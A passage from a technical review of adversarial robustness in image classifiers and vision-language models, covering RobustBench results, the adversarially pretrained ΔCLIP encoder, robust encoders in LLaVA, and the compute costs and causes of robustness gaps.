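The RobustBench leaderboard doesn't record which weights a model started from. The entries from Singh and colleagues started from standard weights, and their best is only two points behind the leader. Places 3, 4 and 6 belong to models that modify or combine finished networks. A later test gave similar robust accuracies for two of Singh and colleagues' models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) reran AutoAttack on 1,000 images and, in its supplementary results, lists 50.1% for their ConvNeXt-T and 53.6% for their ConvNeXt-S, compared with 49.46% and 52.42% on RobustBench.

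On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, models that start from pretrained weights rank far below the top. The WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues leads RobustBench's April 2026 table, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. A modified version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers this to 73.10%, which puts it second. The top ten models all use 20 to 300 million synthetic training images, and none of their descriptions mentions pretrained weights. The adversarially pretrained network of Hendrycks and colleagues ranks 60th, with 54.92% robust accuracy.

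Among the methods covered earlier that start from a standard ImageNet model, HyperAT+ did best under AutoAttack, with 50.47%, which is 23 points below the record. The synthetic images probably explain much of the difference, because the experiments with these methods used only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 57.14% without extra data and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images, although the training recipe also improved between the two. Singh and colleagues adapted their robust ConvNeXt-B from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and got 93.55% clean accuracy, almost the same as the record holder's, but only 58.17% under AutoAttack.

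The leaderboard no longer covers the whole field. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) notes that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024 and that 29 of its 30 ImageNet models used no additional data. It therefore leaves out the web-scale results described below. Bunzel also compared each ImageNet entry with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower, so adversarial training reduces clean accuracy even when it lasts for hundreds of epochs.

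### A CLIP model pretrained on attacked images

In *Double Visual Defense* (January 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP image encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from scratch. They used CLIP's contrastive loss on images that an attack had altered to match the wrong captions, and added a loss that trained the model to write captions. The data came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned web images, and half of the captions were synthetic. The text encoder had gone through ordinary pretraining and stayed frozen.

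Training had three stages:

1. About 5.12 billion images at 112 by 112 pixels, with a two-step attack at 4/255.
2. About 512 million images at 224 by 224 pixels, with a three-step attack at 4/255.
3. About 128 million images at 336 by 336 pixels, with a four-step attack at 8/255.

Most of the learning therefore happened on small images, where each pass through the network is cheap.

For comparison, they tested the TeCoA and FARE encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues had fine-tuned at 4/255. The attacks were the first two in AutoAttack, on 1,000 images per dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy at 4/255. The last column averages over nine datasets, including cars, pets, textures and satellite images:

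| Image encoder | ImageNet | Nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 76.6% / 0.0% | 72.7% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 74.9% / 42.5% | 47.8% / 23.3% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 70.8% / 35.4% | 56.6% / 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | 74.8% / 60.0% | 73.0% / 56.3% |

ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet is 17.5 points higher than TeCoA's and 24.6 higher than FARE's, which the paper summarizes as a lead of about 20 points. That figure understates the difference, because TeCoA and FARE were trained on ImageNet's training images and ΔCLIP was not. On the other nine datasets, ΔCLIP leads by more than 32 points, and its average clean accuracy is no lower than the original CLIP's. Its 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet is about the same as that of the RobustBench leader, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, though RobustBench's tests are somewhat stricter.

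ΔCLIP's lead over the fine-tuned encoders varies a lot between datasets. On Cars, it has 88.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.7% for FARE. On EuroSAT, which consists of satellite images, it has 5.0%, less than either fine-tuned encoder. Its clean accuracy there is 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP. Web-scale adversarial pretraining evidently doesn't make a model robust on kinds of images that are rare on the web.

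Improved fine-tuning has closed little of this gap. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces CARE, which combines TeCoA's text supervision with FARE's embedding matching. With ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, CARE beats TeCoA by almost three points and FARE by nearly eight.

### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its image encoder. In a second version, they attacked the images during LLaVA's instruction tuning as well, the stage in which the model learns to answer questions about images. This is the "double" defence of the title. The scores below are averages over the two captioning and two question-answering datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used:

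| Version of LLaVA | Clean score | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 56.6 | 26.4 | 16.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| ΔCLIP, instruction tuning attacked at 4/255 | 77.9 | 65.9 | 47.6 |
| ΔCLIP, instruction tuning attacked at 8/255 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

Most of the protection comes from the encoder. Using adversarial examples during instruction tuning adds three to five points at the matching budget, but at 8/255 it lowers the clean score by nine points.

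LLaVA with ΔCLIP also keeps its ability to read text in images, which both fine-tuned encoders had damaged. Its clean TextVQA score was 42.7, against 37.0 with the original CLIP and 26.2 with FARE. Part of this advantage may arise because ΔCLIP receives higher-resolution images than the ViT-L/14 encoders in this test.

The difference was smaller for targeted attacks. At 4/255, no attack succeeded against any of the robust encoders. At 16/255, attacks succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE, 26.7% against TeCoA and 3.3% against the strongest double defence. TeCoA's resistance to these attacks is partly an artefact, because LLaVA's captions under attack were often irrelevant to the image, and an irrelevant caption counts as a failed attack.

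Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, tried existing encoders instead of training their own. Theirs were two large image classifiers, ViT-H and ViT-G, which had gone through adversarial pretraining on web images and then adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. They trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model around each encoder. COCO scores are for captions, and TextVQA scores are percentages:

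| Image encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| Sim-CLIP, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 8.9 |
| Robust ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 | 25.1 | 15.9 |
| Robust ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

The robust classifiers more than double the COCO score under attack, but their clean scores are lower than FARE's, and they read text worse. ΔCLIP shows no such loss, perhaps because it learned from captions to the end, while these encoders finished their training on ImageNet's class labels. (Under this stronger attack, Sim-CLIP's earlier lead over FARE on COCO disappears.)

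FARE is at a disadvantage in this comparison. It is designed to replace CLIP in a finished system, so LLaVA's language model never adapted to FARE, although it did adapt to the robust classifiers. Malik and colleagues describe no version of LLaVA retrained around FARE alone, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

They also tested whether a robust encoder fits CLIP's embedding space. For each encoder, they learned a single matrix that maps its features to CLIP's embeddings of the same ImageNet images, then classified attacked images with CLIP's text encoder. The two large encoders kept 40% to 85% accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255, depending on the dataset. A ViT-B and a ResNet-101 trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did much worse. Robust pretraining on ImageNet alone is therefore not a substitute for a robust CLIP, though the large encoders differ from the small ones in both size and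 data.

Adding the original CLIP as a second encoder restored LLaVA's clean COCO score to 125.9 but made the model much less robust. Under a simpler attack at 4/255, the score fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust ViT-G alone, because the attacker only has to fool the weaker encoder.

### The compute

FARE's fine-tuning took about 28 million forward and backward passes, or 0.2% of the number in CLIP's original training. The same count for ΔCLIP gives:

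| Stage | Images | Passes per image | Total passes | Patches per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels, two-step attack | 5.12 billion | 3 | 15.4 billion | 64 |
| 224 pixels, three-step attack | 0.51 billion | 4 | 2.0 billion | 256 |
| 336 pixels, four-step attack | 0.13 billion | 5 | 0.6 billion | 576 |

The total is 18 billion passes, about 640 times as many as for FARE. However, some passes take more computation than others, because the computation in each pass grows roughly with the number of patches multiplied by the number of weights. ΔCLIP's ViT-H has 632 million weights, while the ViT-L/14 has 304 million and normally processes 256 patches. By this measure, training ΔCLIP's image encoder took about 540 times as much computation as FARE, but only about 1.2 times as much as the original training of a CLIP ViT-L/14.

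That is surprisingly little, since Wang, Xie and colleagues say adversarial training usually takes five to ten times as much compute as ordinary training. They reduced the compute by using small images, short attacks and fewer than half as many image presentations as CLIP's original training. The estimate leaves out the ordinary pretraining of the text encoder. The whole ΔCLIP run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. A developer who is about to train a CLIP model anyway could therefore make it robust without using ten times the compute, but for everyone else the relevant figure is the 540.

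Work on ImageNet classifiers gives an idea of how much robustness large amounts of compute can add. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the kind of encoder that Malik and colleagues later used. Their largest model, a ViT-g with about a billion weights, has 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, and beat the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. The first 5.12 billion of its training images were only 84 pixels wide, so by the same rough measure the run needed about 60% of the compute of CLIP's original training. The smaller ViT-H reached 69.8% robust accuracy, so 60% more weights added 1.2 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented at ICCV in 2025, reports 71.54% from scaling up the model and the number of synthetic training images.

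### What explains the gap

ΔCLIP uses a larger network and larger input images than FARE. It also trains on different data, with captions, has a final stage at 8/255, and uses more than 2,000 times as many image presentations. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, but other results narrow down the causes.

Model size seems to matter little. With FARE, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' ViT-H/14 was less than a point more robust than ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, though it was trained for fewer steps. Higher resolution probably adds a point or two. Singh and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt-B on 224-pixel images, and testing it on 256-pixel images raised its accuracy at 4/255 from 56.1% to 57.3%.

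Training length explains much of the gap on ImageNet, and web data is not essential there. The ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on ImageNet alone has 50.0% robust accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the TeCoA ViT-L/14, even though it has less than a third as many weights and faced a stricter test. Its adversarial training took only about one and a half times as much computation as TeCoA's. Fine-tuning CLIP for two epochs with a ten-step attack is therefore a poor use of compute for someone who only wants a robust ImageNet classifier. Fine-tuning in TeCoA and FARE is kept short to preserve the rest of CLIP's knowledge.

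On other datasets, the variety of the training images probably matters more. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that short fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet, and Xing and colleagues attribute the limited transfer of robustness to fine-tuning on a classification dataset. But when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on a million web images with CLIP's own loss, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was only 2.8 points higher than after fine-tuning with TeCoA on ImageNet. Switching to web data is therefore not enough by itself, and better transfer may require far more of that data and far longer training.

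The training data also affect clean accuracy. An undefended CLIP model trained on a public collection of 400 million web images has 89.6% clean accuracy on Cars, while the original CLIP ViT-L/14 has 77.9%. Some of ΔCLIP's large lead on Cars is therefore unrelated to adversarial training. The effect of the 8/255 stage is unknown, since the paper doesn't compare it with a final stage at 4/255.

None of this shows that random weights are a better starting point for a robust CLIP. Testing that would require adversarially fine-tuning a standard CLIP model on billions of web images and comparing it with ΔCLIP. The ImageNet results of Singh and colleagues suggest that starting from the standard model would work at least as well, and it might need less training.

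In *Double Visual Defense*, by contrast, adversarial instruction tuning worked on a LLaVA with the adversarially pretrained ΔCLIP but produced "a completely crashed model" on a LLaVA with the original CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial pretraining is important. However, they describe only attacks with a fixed budget of 4/255 or 8/255, which may have contributed to the crash. Standard classifiers also often collapsed under a fixed budget until Ngnawé and colleagues raised it gradually.
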